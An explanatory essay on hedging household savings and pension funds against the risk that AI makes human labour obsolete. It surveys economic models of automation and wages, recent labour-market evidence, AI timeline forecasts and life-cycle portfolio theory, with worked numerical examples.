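# How households and pension funds can hedge against AI making human labour obsolete

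## Future pay as an asset that AI could destroy

Labour obsolescence is when AI does nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can, so that most wages collapse. Nobody knows whether or when this will happen. For most working people, future pay is by far their largest asset, and it would lose its value. Hedging against labour obsolescence means also holding assets that would gain value if pay collapsed. Households can do some of this with their savings. Pension funds, which owe income to people who have stopped working, face a related problem, but the calculations differ.

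Economists call the present value of a person's future after-tax pay "human capital". Huggett and Kaplan (2016) note that it is commonly thought to be by far the most valuable asset most people own. Lustig, van Nieuwerburgh and Verdelhan estimate that it makes up 90% of the average American household's total wealth. *Optimal Savings and Portfolio Choice with Risky Labor Income and Reference-Dependent Preferences* (van Bilsen, Laeven and Nijman, 2023) takes that figure as its starting point.

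### What a working life is worth

A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. If that return is 4% a year after inflation, then 60,000 dollars due in one year is worth 60,000 / 1.04, or about 57,700, now. The same pay due in 35 years is worth only about 15,200. Human capital is the sum of these discounted amounts over every working year that remains. For level pay Y, a discount rate r and n years to retirement, the sum shortens to

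H = Y × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Two hypothetical households, one aged 30 and the other 55, each bring home $60,000 a year after tax, expect no raises beyond inflation and will retire at 65.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Working years left | 35 | 10 |
| Human capital at 4% | $1,120,000 | $487,000 |
| Savings | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Total wealth | $1,170,000 | $1,087,000 |
| Human capital as a share of the total | 96% | 45% |
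| Loss if pay stops now | $1,120,000 | $487,000 |
| Loss if pay stops in ten years | $633,000 | nothing |

The totals are close, and the positions could hardly be more different. If pay stopped tomorrow, the younger household's savings would replace ten months of it; the older household's would replace ten years, even if they earned nothing further. Timing matters as much as size. A collapse ten years from now would cost the 30-year-old more than half of total wealth, measured in today's money, while the 55-year-old would already have retired. (That household would still have to worry about its savings and its pension.)

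The 4% discount rate is an assumption, and the estimate is sensitive to it. At 2%, the younger household's human capital is worth 1.5 million dollars, and at 6%, about 870,000. No market price can settle which rate is right, because nobody trades careers. Van Bilsen and colleagues show formally that when people cannot trade the risk in their pay, any price for that risk is consistent with the prices of the assets they can trade. Much of the older theory avoided this problem by treating pay as riskless, like the interest on a government bond. That was a tolerable simplification for a tenured teacher in 1992, but it excludes the possibility that AI makes human labour obsolete.

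### Hedges, bets and diversification

A hedge is an asset that gains in the situations where the thing it protects loses. For example, in October 2026 a Los Angeles hospitality group with 25 bars, several of them near Dodger Stadium, stood to lose trade if the Dodgers went out of the playoffs early. It put 60,000 dollars into a contract that would pay if the team missed the World Series, using Kalshi, an exchange for yes-or-no contracts on future events. The team missed the World Series, and the contract returned almost twice the stake, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Prediction markets are now ‘bespoke insurance’ for businesses*.

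Whether the contract is a hedge or a bet depends on what else the buyer owns. It offset a risk the bar owner already had, but would have exposed a stranger with no bars to a new one. CBS News' *Small businesses roll the dice on Kalshi to manage their risks* (2026) describes another case, in which a cinema chain asked Kalshi for a contract on the number of films the studios release, so that it could hedge with something other people use to bet.

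A hedge can be worth buying even if its owner expects to lose money on it. A property manager in the ski town of Big Sky bought a contract that pays out if the mountain opens late and nothing if it opens on time. Kalshi described the purchase in a marketing email, which Gouker (2026) reprinted in *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge*. The manager presumably hopes the mountain opens on time, even though the contract would then lose money. A bet that doesn't offset another loss is worth making only if the buyer thinks the price is wrong.

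The distinction between betting and hedging also applies to AI shares. Someone who buys them because they think the market underrates AI is betting. An office worker who buys them because they fear losing their career to AI is hedging, provided the shares would rise if that happened. An engineer whose salary and bonus already rise and fall with the AI industry may be doing neither, because more AI shares would add to a risk the engineer already has. This is true at least in scenarios short of full labour obsolescence, in which the engineer would lose their job too.

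A hedge that gains value when wages fall can still be far too small to cover the loss. Suppose the 30-year-old put all 50,000 dollars into shares and the shares tripled just as wages vanished. The gain would be 100,000 dollars, or about 9% of the human capital lost. For the 55-year-old, the same tripling would bring in 1.2 million dollars, more than twice the loss.

Diversification, unlike hedging, means spreading money over many assets so that the failure of any one does little harm. It works to the extent that the assets fail for separate reasons. A couple in two unrelated trades is diversified against an ordinary layoff, but the second job offers little protection against labour obsolescence, because the same cause would eliminate both jobs. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification*, a blog post of May 2026, argues that AI has become a single dominant risk in people's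 savings as well as in their careers, because a few technology and AI companies have driven much of the recent rise in American share prices. The post adds that the two risks "possibly" offset each other to some degree. If they do, shares are a hedge for wages, but if they don't, a worker who owns shares is exposed to the same risk through both wages and savings.

### Why nobody can sell or insure a career

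The obvious way to reduce this risk would be for workers to sell a share of their future pay, just as a family with too much of its wealth in one building can sell all or half of the building.

Milton Friedman's 1955 essay *The Role of Government in Education* explains why training a person is harder to finance than buying a machine. If a borrower defaults, the lender can seize a machine but not a person, and even if the law allowed it, the person's earnings would depend on their willingness to work. Friedman proposed that investors instead buy a fixed fraction of a student's future earnings. He saw no legal obstacle to such contracts, though he called them economically equivalent to "partial slavery". He attributed their rarity mainly to the cost of tracking people's incomes for decades, and partly to public distaste and the rules that bind life insurers.

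Later work found a deeper obstacle, which is that people know things about their own prospects that a buyer does not, so those who expect to earn least are the keenest to sell. As people with better prospects leave the market, the terms worsen for those who stay, until the market collapses. Herbst and Hendren (2021), in *Opportunity Unraveled*, measured this effect using a survey that asked more than 20,000 first-year American college students what they expected to earn and followed up five years later. For an investor to break even, the median student would have to give up $1.64 of expected future income, in present value, for every dollar received. They estimate that nobody would accept those terms.

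Insurance against losing a job fails in much the same way. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used a survey that asked American workers over 50 to estimate their percentage chance of losing their job within a year. The answers predicted later job loss even after Hendren allowed for occupation, industry, wage, tenure and other facts an insurer could observe. Such a policy would attract workers at high risk of losing their jobs, so insurers would need to charge at least 70% above the average cost of claims, and probably more than 300%. Hendren's higher estimates suggest workers would be willing to pay a markup of around 60%. One American company started selling such policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009.

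This applies only partly to AI. A bookkeeper may well sense that her firm is about to cut her job, but she knows little more than an insurer does about whether AI will take over bookkeeping everywhere. Private knowledge should therefore be a smaller obstacle to insuring against labour obsolescence than to insuring against layoffs. The problem would instead be that everybody claims at once, whereas ordinary insurance relies on the premiums of the many who suffer no loss to pay the few who do.

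The products on sale are correspondingly modest. Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* reported that in May 2025 a start-up called Singularity announced cover for workers whose jobs AI eliminates. The policy pays up to half of net pay for 3, 6 or 12 months if the worker is laid off and the company's own index of AI displacement is high enough. Either household above would receive at most 30,000 dollars, which is under 3% of the younger one's human capital. Kalshi has also begun to offer consumers something like insurance, but at the end of November 2026 it covered weather and concerts, according to Gouker (2026), in *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer 'Insurance' Business With Kalshi Cover*. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that public unemployment insurance replaces only part of a worker's wages. Litan (2026) has costed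 a wider "transition insurance" in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, but it is still a proposal.

In *robots took most jobs insurance*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes an asset that would insure workers against this loss. The event it covers must be defined precisely, for example as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. A broad fund of shares, bonds and property from around the world is then split into two claims. One turns into the fund if the event happens by a set date, and the other does if it does not. Workers buy the first claim, and investors who doubt the danger buy the second. No insurer has to find the money when the event happens, because the fund already holds the assets, and private knowledge hardly matters, because the event is public.

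The design is neat, but Hanson admits he has persuaded nobody to pursue it. Regulation may forbid selling such claims to workers. Cost is also a bigger problem than Hanson allows. He estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but at a fair price that would replace only one year's wage. Insuring the 30-year-old's full $1.12 million at the same risk would cost about $11,200 in the first year, nearly a fifth of take-home pay, before any profit for the seller.

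Economists call markets incomplete when people cannot buy the assets they need for a full hedge. In the model of van Bilsen and colleagues, share prices and pay are both risky but workers can trade only one risky asset, so they cannot hedge all of the risk in their pay. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the paper's outline, and AI agents wrote nearly all of it. Its main example assumes, for illustration, that a leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, which leaves the household 25% poorer. The natural hedge would be a stake in the companies that gain, but founders and early investors hold much of that stake privately, and some of the companies may not exist yet. That leaves listed AI shares, which are a partial hedge at best.

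### What people can buy, and what a pension fund owes

The assets available today are familiar. A share is part-ownership of a company, and its value depends on the profits that investors expect. A bond is a loan to a government or company that pays interest and is repaid on a set date. An annuity turns a lump sum into an income for life, so the insurer bears the cost if the buyer lives to 100.

A defined contribution pension pays out whatever the member's own pot is worth, so the member carries the investment risk and the pot is part of the household's savings. A defined benefit pension promises a set income, usually based on salary and years of service, and the fund, or the employer backing it, must provide the money.

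A defined benefit fund is exposed to falling wages because part of its income comes from contributions, which employers and members usually pay as a percentage of wages. If wages collapse, contributions shrink too, but the fund still owes the pensions it has already promised, with payments due over decades. People without jobs earn no new pension rights, so a fund that already holds enough to cover its promises could manage without contributions, as long as its investments held up. A fund with 80 dollars for every 100 it has promised relies on contributions from future payroll for the other 20, so its position depends on whether the employer could still pay after wages collapsed. A manufacturer that has automated its factories may be richer than ever and still liable for the pensions, whereas a city that relies on taxes on wages could become unable to pay.

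The fund also gains less from a boom than its members do. If shares triple, the 55-year-old is richer, but the fund still owes the same pensions. Once it can pay them all, extra money helps it much less than a shortfall would hurt it. So a portfolio that suits a worker who fears for her job may be wrong for the fund that will pay her pension.

Households and pension funds both have to take their decisions in order, because each decision depends on the one before. A household starts with the futures worth planning for: ordinary growth, a capital boom in which pay collapses and shares surge, a double loss in which both fall, and an AI bust that hits shares but spares most jobs. Next it measures its exposure to these futures and works out how much of its savings to hold in shares as a result, then how much to save and how much to keep in cash. Before it relies on shares as a hedge, it needs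 to check whether they do gain when wages fall. After that, it can choose among broad share funds, AI companies, bonds and property, and decide whether and when to buy an annuity. A pension fund first resets its actuarial assumptions, which are the forecasts of wages, lifespans and returns behind its promises. It then sets its investments and tests them against the same four futures. No private buyer can hedge any loss that still remains, so it becomes a matter for politics.

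## Deciding which futures to plan for

A household has to judge roughly how likely AI is to become able to do nearly all work, and what would probably happen to pay and share prices if it did. There is a good theoretical argument that pay could collapse while the owners of capital become far richer, but it rests on assumptions that may prove false, and nothing in the labour market yet looks like a collapse.

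### How pay could fall in a booming economy

In a competitive market, employers pay a worker about as much as one more worker would add to output. That amount depends on how much land, equipment and other resources there are to work with. The tenth person on a farm adds less than the first because the farm is still the same size. Human populations grow slowly, so the supply of machinery, buildings and power stations has usually kept up, and pay has risen. AI workers could multiply much faster, since a company can copy software onto as many chips as it can buy.

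Suppose an economy has 100 people and 100 units of everything else that production needs, such as land, buildings, machinery and electricity. Let its output be the square root of the number of workers (N) times the other inputs (Z):

Y = √(N × Z)

That comes to 100. With this formula, half of output goes to workers and half to the owners of the other inputs. Now companies add 4,900 AI workers, each able to do anything a person can, while the other inputs only double.

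| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| AI workers | 0 | 4,900 |
| Other inputs | 100 | 200 |
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pay per person | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Income per unit of other inputs | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| People's pay as a share of output | 50% | 1% |

Output rises tenfold and pay falls by 80%. People are as good at their jobs as ever, but no employer will pay them more than an AI worker costs for the same work. The owners of the AI workers collect 490 of the 1,000 units of output, and the owners of the other inputs collect 500.

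Pay falls because the number of workers grows 50-fold while the other inputs only double. If the other inputs had also grown 50-fold, pay would have stayed at 0.50. The size of the fall also depends on the formula. If workers initially received two-thirds of output, which is closer to the real figure, the same growth would cut pay by 66%.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to survive. They also call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. People would live on investments, rent and government payments, much as Qatar's citizens live well while migrants make up 94% of the workforce. The authors think even a little capital would probably be enough for a comfortable retirement. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest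 in that conclusion. The fall in wages follows from the economics, but generous government payments would depend on political decisions.

### Why pay might hold

The example assumes that AI can do every job. Korinek and Suh (2024) relax that assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task a person can. They split all work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least and advances at a pace they set in advance. Once a task can be automated, a unit of capital does it as well as a worker. The tasks also depend on one another, so doing more of one is little use without doing more of the others.

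Automation raises pay while plenty of tasks still need people, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Eventually workers crowd into so few tasks that they are no longer scarce, and each earns only what a unit of capital earns. Pay can then fall suddenly. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, pay rises until machines can do about 80% of tasks, starts to fall at about 83%, and ends up 85% lower.

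Saving and investment push pay up, because more capital makes labour relatively scarcer. Korinek and Suh describe a race between this effect and automation. If some human tasks will always be beyond machines, their parameters imply that pay keeps rising as long as the share of tasks that need people shrinks by less than about 18% a year. If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it, and pay collapses however much people save.

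They simulate four cases:

| Pace of automation | What happens to pay |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rises almost in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before automation is complete |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| A burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

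These runs appear stylised, but their parameters imply that in a collapse, pay ends up about 64% below its starting level while the yearly return on a unit of capital roughly triples.

That is the return on machines in use, not a share price. The outlook for pay is worse if production also needs a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals. When Korinek and Suh assume that such a resource receives 10% of output, pay peaks after about 10 years even at the slowest pace of automation. The outlook improves if people insist on human priests, judges and the like, because enough of those jobs could keep labour scarce.

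Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about the level of pay. He assumes that AI can eventually do any job with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Since computing power is never free, people can still earn up to the price of the computing power an AI would need to do their job. AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as energy and science. People may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality and live performance, but their pay no longer rises with the economy, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

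Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to. This argument fails if anything besides computing power and human skill is scarce. In the square-root example, the people in the zone would also need land and electricity, and the owners of AI workers could outbid them. Restrepo acknowledges this exception, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Much of the disagreement about wages is therefore about whether AI workers need something that cannot multiply as fast as they do.

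Restrepo's result is also compatible with a painful fall in wages, because he compares them with wages in an economy that has no computing power, not with their peak on the way to full automation. The collapse that Korinek and Suh describe likewise takes wages back to what they would be if nobody had ever automated anything. Total pay can also stay steady while bookkeepers or programmers lose most of their income.

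Restrepo finds that a shortage of computing power would protect workers for a while, because automation would be gradual and total wages would rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and software is the limit, jobs are automated as soon as the software works, and pay can drop suddenly. But in Korinek and Suh's model, slow investment hurts workers, because automation advances at the same pace whether or not there is enough capital to keep labour scarce.

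Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, argue that pay could rise in the nearer term. They estimate their model from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, and use language models to rate how AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task. Simpler tasks let less skilled workers compete for better jobs. In their model, moderate AI progress raises average wages by 28%, but by only 0.3% once they include the costs of adopting AI. Some tasks in the model always need people, so it does not cover a future in which human labour is obsolete.

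### Jobs and pay so far

The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs that AI can partly do, such as software development and customer service, with young workers in less exposed jobs. By September 2025, employment in the exposed jobs had fallen 16% relative to the others. In the paper's August 2026 revision, with records up to June 2026, the gap is 19%.

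Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers find no widespread job losses across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay did not change in the same way. The researchers don't claim AI caused the gap. The gap narrows when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

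*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs across all ages than its pre-pandemic trend implies, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

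Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, find lower pay but no detectable loss of jobs, almost the reverse of the payroll study's results. Working for the investment firm Apollo, they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to measure exposure to AI. Real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023. They put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The payroll study measures young workers' jobs and this one measures wages in whole occupations, but their conflicting results are still a reason not to rely heavily on either.

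Other researchers have found less evidence that AI is reducing employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Danish research that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

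These effects are far from labour obsolescence. The 13% fall in earnings applies to one of the worst-affected groups, whereas obsolescence would mean most workers losing most of their pay. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI eliminates a net total of about 16,000 American jobs a month (reported in Gioino, 2026, *AI’s entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers’ retirement plans*). At that rate, eliminating ten million jobs would take about 52 years.

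### Four scenarios

A calm labour market is weak evidence about what comes later. In Korinek and Suh's example, pay is still rising when machines can do four-fifths of all tasks. A plan therefore has to cover both futures where pay collapses and futures where it doesn't.

| Scenario | Change in pay | Change in shares | $60,000 of yearly pay becomes | $100 of shares becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
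| Ordinary growth | none | none | $60,000 | $100 |
| Capital boom | down 80% | tripled | $12,000 | $300 |
| Double loss | down 80% | down 20% | $12,000 | $80 |
| AI bust | down 10% | down 40% | $54,000 | $60 |

These round numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Each is a one-off, lasting change after inflation, compared with what would have happened otherwise. "Shares" means a broad fund of listed companies.

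Most financial plans already assume ordinary growth. This scenario can also represent futures in which AI raises pay, as in Althoff and Reichardt's model, because nobody needs to hedge against higher pay.

In the capital boom, pay falls as far as it did in the square-root example. Shares rise much less than output did in that example, because listed companies would miss some of the gains, as in Chen's example, and governments would tax some of the rest.

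In the double loss, listed shares fall because so much of the gain goes elsewhere. Governments might tax profits heavily, or private AI companies might take business from listed ones. Companies that sell to ordinary households would also lose customers, as in a scenario from Citrini Research. This is the worst of the four futures for a worker who relied on shares as a hedge.

The AI bust is the future in which investors have paid too much for AI. Gioino reports that the ten largest mutual funds in American workplace pensions hold an average of 38% of their assets in technology and communication companies. If those shares fell by 70% and the rest by 22%, such a fund would lose about 40%. The recession that followed could plausibly cost workers a tenth of their pay. Someone who had bought extra AI shares to hedge against the capital boom would lose even more.

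### Turning a forecast into a yearly risk

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be able to do most work. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. The group published quickly and warns of possible modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance.

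A panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047. The panel's forecasts may already be out of date. Before the survey closed, METR found that an Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% reliability. That was already within the range of the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year.

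Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and pay could collapse much later or not at all. The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. At five times the cost, employers would keep the person. Even cheap AI could replace millions of workers only if there were enough chips to run it, and companies and regulators would need time to adapt.

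To gauge how large economists expect this delay to be, Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose that by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The economists still expected the economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year. They expected 55% of adults to be in work or looking for it in 2050, down from 62% now, and attributed about half of that decline, or ten million jobs, to AI. These forecasts may be too cautious. The economists cited past technologies and slow adoption, but people had to install those technologies, and AI this capable could do much of the installing. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

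To use a forecast in a financial plan, a household needs to turn it into an obsolescence hazard, the probability that pay collapses in a given year if it has not done so already. If the hazard is the same every year, and p is the probability of a collapse within n years, then

hazard = −ln(1 − p) / n

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a median date, p is 0.5 and the top line is 0.693. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 is 24 years, so a median of 2050 gives 0.693 / 24, or about 2.9% a year.

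That figure assumes that AGI is certain to arrive and that pay collapses as soon as it does. If we allow for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the probability that it arrives by 2050 drops from 50% to 40%, and the hazard is 2.1%. The table shows how far the hazard falls under two further, illustrative assumptions. For the AI Futures Project, the table uses the middle of the range, a 50% chance by the end of 2027.

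| When pay collapses | Expert panel | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as AI is capable | 2.1% a year | about 50% in 2027 |
| Ten years later | 1.5% a year | 6.3% a year |
| Ten years later, and only in half of cases | 0.7% a year | 2.6% a year |

Assumptions about the economy matter about as much as the date. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast but expects a slow and uncertain effect on pay gets a figure close to the 2.9% implied by a literal reading of the panel's median. Assuming a constant hazard also oversimplifies the risk. The panel puts a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, which implies a risk that starts lower and rises over time.

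If the annual chance of pay collapsing is 2.9%, the 30-year-old has a 64% chance of seeing it happen before retiring at 65, and the 55-year-old has a 25% chance. If the annual chance is 0.7%, those figures fall to 22% and 7%. It is reasonable to plan with 2.9%, provided the plan would still make sense if the true figure were below 1%. The 2.9% covers both the capital boom and the double loss, and neither forecast includes separate odds for each.

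## Measuring the exposure and the equity share it implies

A household that plans for a 2.9% yearly risk of collapse has to decide how much of its savings to hold in company shares. Economists calculate this fraction, called the equity share, with life-cycle models, which describe how a person should save, spend and invest from first job to death. The simplest model treats future pay as risk-free and implies that the 30-year-old should borrow heavily to buy shares. Models in which pay can fall put the equity share at around half of savings, and in one case at zero. Labour obsolescence differs from both cases because shares might rise just as pay collapses.

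### The rule when pay is safe

Consider first an investor who has savings but no job. Suppose shares return μ a year more than a safe bond on average, and their returns have a variance of σ². If the investor puts a fraction w of their wealth into shares, the average return goes up by w × μ, but the risk goes up too. In the standard model, a cautious investor picks the w that maximises

w × μ − ½ × γ × w² × σ²

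where γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, or how strongly a person dislikes uncertain spending. Someone with a gamma of 5 would give up about 2.4% of their spending to avoid an even chance of spending 10% more or 10% less. The penalty for risk grows with the square of w, so each extra share costs the investor more in risk than the one before. The best fraction is

w = μ / (γ × σ²)

Robert Merton published this result in 1969. If shares return 4% more than bonds, with a volatility (standard deviation) of 18% a year, an investor with a gamma of 5 should hold 0.04 / (5 × 0.0324), or 24.7%, of their wealth in shares.

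This figure is the same at every age, but only under very restrictive conditions, as Campbell, Cocco and colleagues pointed out in 2001. The most troubling condition is that the investor earns nothing from work.

Bodie, Merton and Samuelson (1992), in *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model*, brought pay into the calculation. If pay is certain, human capital (H) resembles a large holding of safe bonds that the worker cannot sell. The worker should therefore apply Merton's fraction to total wealth, which is savings (F) plus human capital, and buy shares worth w × (F + H). Dividing by savings gives the standard rule:

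equity share = μ / (γ × σ²) × (1 + H / F)

| | Aged 30 | Aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings (F) | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Human capital (H) | $1,120,000 | $487,000 |
| H / F | 22.4 | 0.81 |
| Shares to hold | $289,000 | $268,000 |
| Equity share | 578% | 45% |

The two households should own nearly the same amount of shares, but the younger one has only $50,000 in savings. It would have to borrow the remaining $239,000, and a 17% fall in share prices would then wipe out its savings. Few lenders would accept future earnings as security, so most models cap the equity share at 100%.

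*Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle when the Stock and Labor Markets are Cointegrated* (Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein, 2007) quotes a popular rule of thumb that the percentage of a portfolio held in shares should be 100 minus your age. That gives 70% at age 30 and 45% at 55. The formula also gives 45% for the 55-year-old household, but this is a coincidence, because age affects the formula's result only through savings and remaining pay. If that household had saved $200,000 instead of $600,000, the formula would give an equity share of 85%.

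Chatbots now also advise people to hold less of their portfolio in shares as they age. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Financial Advice* that following GPT-5.2's advice would move people towards this pattern and towards larger savings buffers.

The older household's 45% equity share is sensitive to the assumed gamma and excess return. It would be 75% with a gamma of 3 and 22% with a gamma of 10. Each additional percentage point of excess return raises it by about 11 points. Marginal Revolution suggests that this return should rise if AI threatens both people's savings and their careers, since investors would want a reward for bearing that risk. The discount rate matters much less here. Truly safe pay should arguably be discounted at a rate closer to 2% than 4%, but that would raise the share only to 47%. None of these changes brings the 30-year-old's share close to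 100%.

### When pay can fall

Bodie and colleagues were mainly interested in how flexible work affects investing. Someone who can work longer hours or retire later after a bad year in the markets can take more risk, and young people have the most time to make these adjustments. This argument is sensible in ordinary times, but after an 80% fall in pay, an extra hour of work brings in a fifth of what it used to. Extra work would therefore help least in the double loss, when a shareholder would need the income most.

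Viceira (1999), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice for Long-Horizon Investors with Nontradable Labor Income*, modelled investors whose pay fluctuates and who cannot insure it. If those fluctuations are unrelated to stock prices, workers should still hold a larger part of their savings in stocks than retired people do. More volatile pay lowers the equity share and raises saving, with a larger effect on saving. If pay tends to fall when stocks do, the equity share drops further and can end up below a retired person's, because stocks then lose value just when the worker needs money.

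Cocco, Gomes and Maenhout (2005), in *Consumption and Portfolio Choice over the Life Cycle*, built a more realistic model, in which workers cannot borrow against future pay. The equity share still roughly falls with age. They also calculated how much people lose by investing badly. Ignoring pay altogether causes a large loss, while ignoring only the risk in it causes a loss about a tenth as large, unless there is some chance of a disastrous fall in pay.

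*Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk* (Bagliano, Fugazza and Nicodano, 2023) examines that exception. In its model, workers have a 4% chance of losing their jobs each year, and 15% of those who do are still out of work a year later. The long-term unemployed lose 20% of their future earning power on average, but about three-quarters of them lose less than 1.5%, while a few lose nearly everything. An employed person therefore has only about a 0.15% chance each year of losing their job and going on to lose more than 1.5% of their future earning power.

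Without unemployment, the model gives an equity share of about 100% for young workers and 80% at retirement. If every long-term unemployed person loses exactly 20%, those figures barely change. With the uneven losses, which also average 20%, the equity share drops to 45–50% throughout working life. The small chance of ruin causes the drop. Part of it occurs because worried workers save more, which makes their human capital smaller relative to their savings.

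Chang, Hong and Karabarbounis (2017), in *Labor-Market Uncertainty and Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, reach a similar figure without including disasters. In their model, young workers face high unemployment, change occupations often and don't yet know how good they are at their work. These risks cut the average equity share from 83% to 56%. Because the risks are greatest early in a career, young workers hold less in shares than middle-aged ones, the opposite of what the standard rule implies.

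### When pay follows shares

The main results of all these models assume that unexpected falls in a worker's pay are unrelated to the stock market. Benzoni and colleagues instead assume that pay and company dividends can drift apart for years, but that the ratio between them always returns to its long-run level, with about 15% of the gap closing each year. A crash in shares therefore has almost no effect on pay the next year but lowers it over the following decade or so. A 20-year-old will bear the full loss of pay, unlike a 60-year-old, who will retire before most of it happens.

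If a fraction b of human capital behaves like shares, the worker already owns the equivalent of b × H in shares and should subtract it:

equity share = μ / (γ × σ²) × (1 + H / F) − b × H / F

In this simplified version, the 30-year-old should own no shares if b is above 26%, and the 55-year-old should own none if it is above 55%. Benzoni and colleagues estimate that b is about 50% for a 20-year-old, stays there for the first half of a career and then falls quickly to zero. Their full model, which also includes each worker's individual risks, gives an equity share of zero for the young. If people can sell shares short to profit from falling prices, young workers do so. The equity share then rises with age, peaks about seven years before retirement and falls slightly.

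All the models in the table use a gamma of 5, though their other assumptions differ.

| Model | How pay can fall | Equity share when young | Equity share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unemployment, as in Cocco and colleagues | Ordinary ups and downs | about 100% | about 80% at retirement |
| Bagliano and colleagues | Rare personal disasters | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Chang and colleagues | Job loss, career changes, unknown ability | 48% | 59% in the early 40s |
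| Benzoni and colleagues | Follows dividends in the long run | 0% | highest about 7 years before retirement |
| Actual US households with risky assets | | 42% | 50% in the early 60s |

The last row, which Chang and colleagues took from surveys between 1998 and 2007, is closest to the models with job-market risk. That doesn't prove people are hedging, since they may hold few shares for other reasons. In *Countercyclical Income Risk and Portfolio Choices*, Catherine, Sodini and Zhang (2022) found better evidence in Swedish records. Workers who are more likely to suffer a large drop in income when the stock market does badly hold fewer shares. The pattern holds even between identical twins, and it fades as workers approach retirement and have less future pay to lose.

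The zero in the table depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Benzoni and colleagues find that someone with a gamma of 3 should invest heavily in shares from the start. When they lower the assumed extra return on shares over bonds from 6% to 4% and let share prices partly recover after a fall, a young worker with a gamma of 5 should put everything into shares. The evidence for a long-run link between pay and dividends is also inconclusive, because American records from 1929 to 2004 support one but the postwar records alone are too short to confirm it.

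A deeper problem with using the model to plan for AI is that it rules out a capital boom in which labour's share of income falls towards zero, the case in which equities would be most useful as a hedge. Benzoni and colleagues defend the long-run link partly on the grounds that, without it, labour's share would drift towards zero or one, which they consider implausible. The model is still a good guide to an AI bust, in which equities crash and pay follows.

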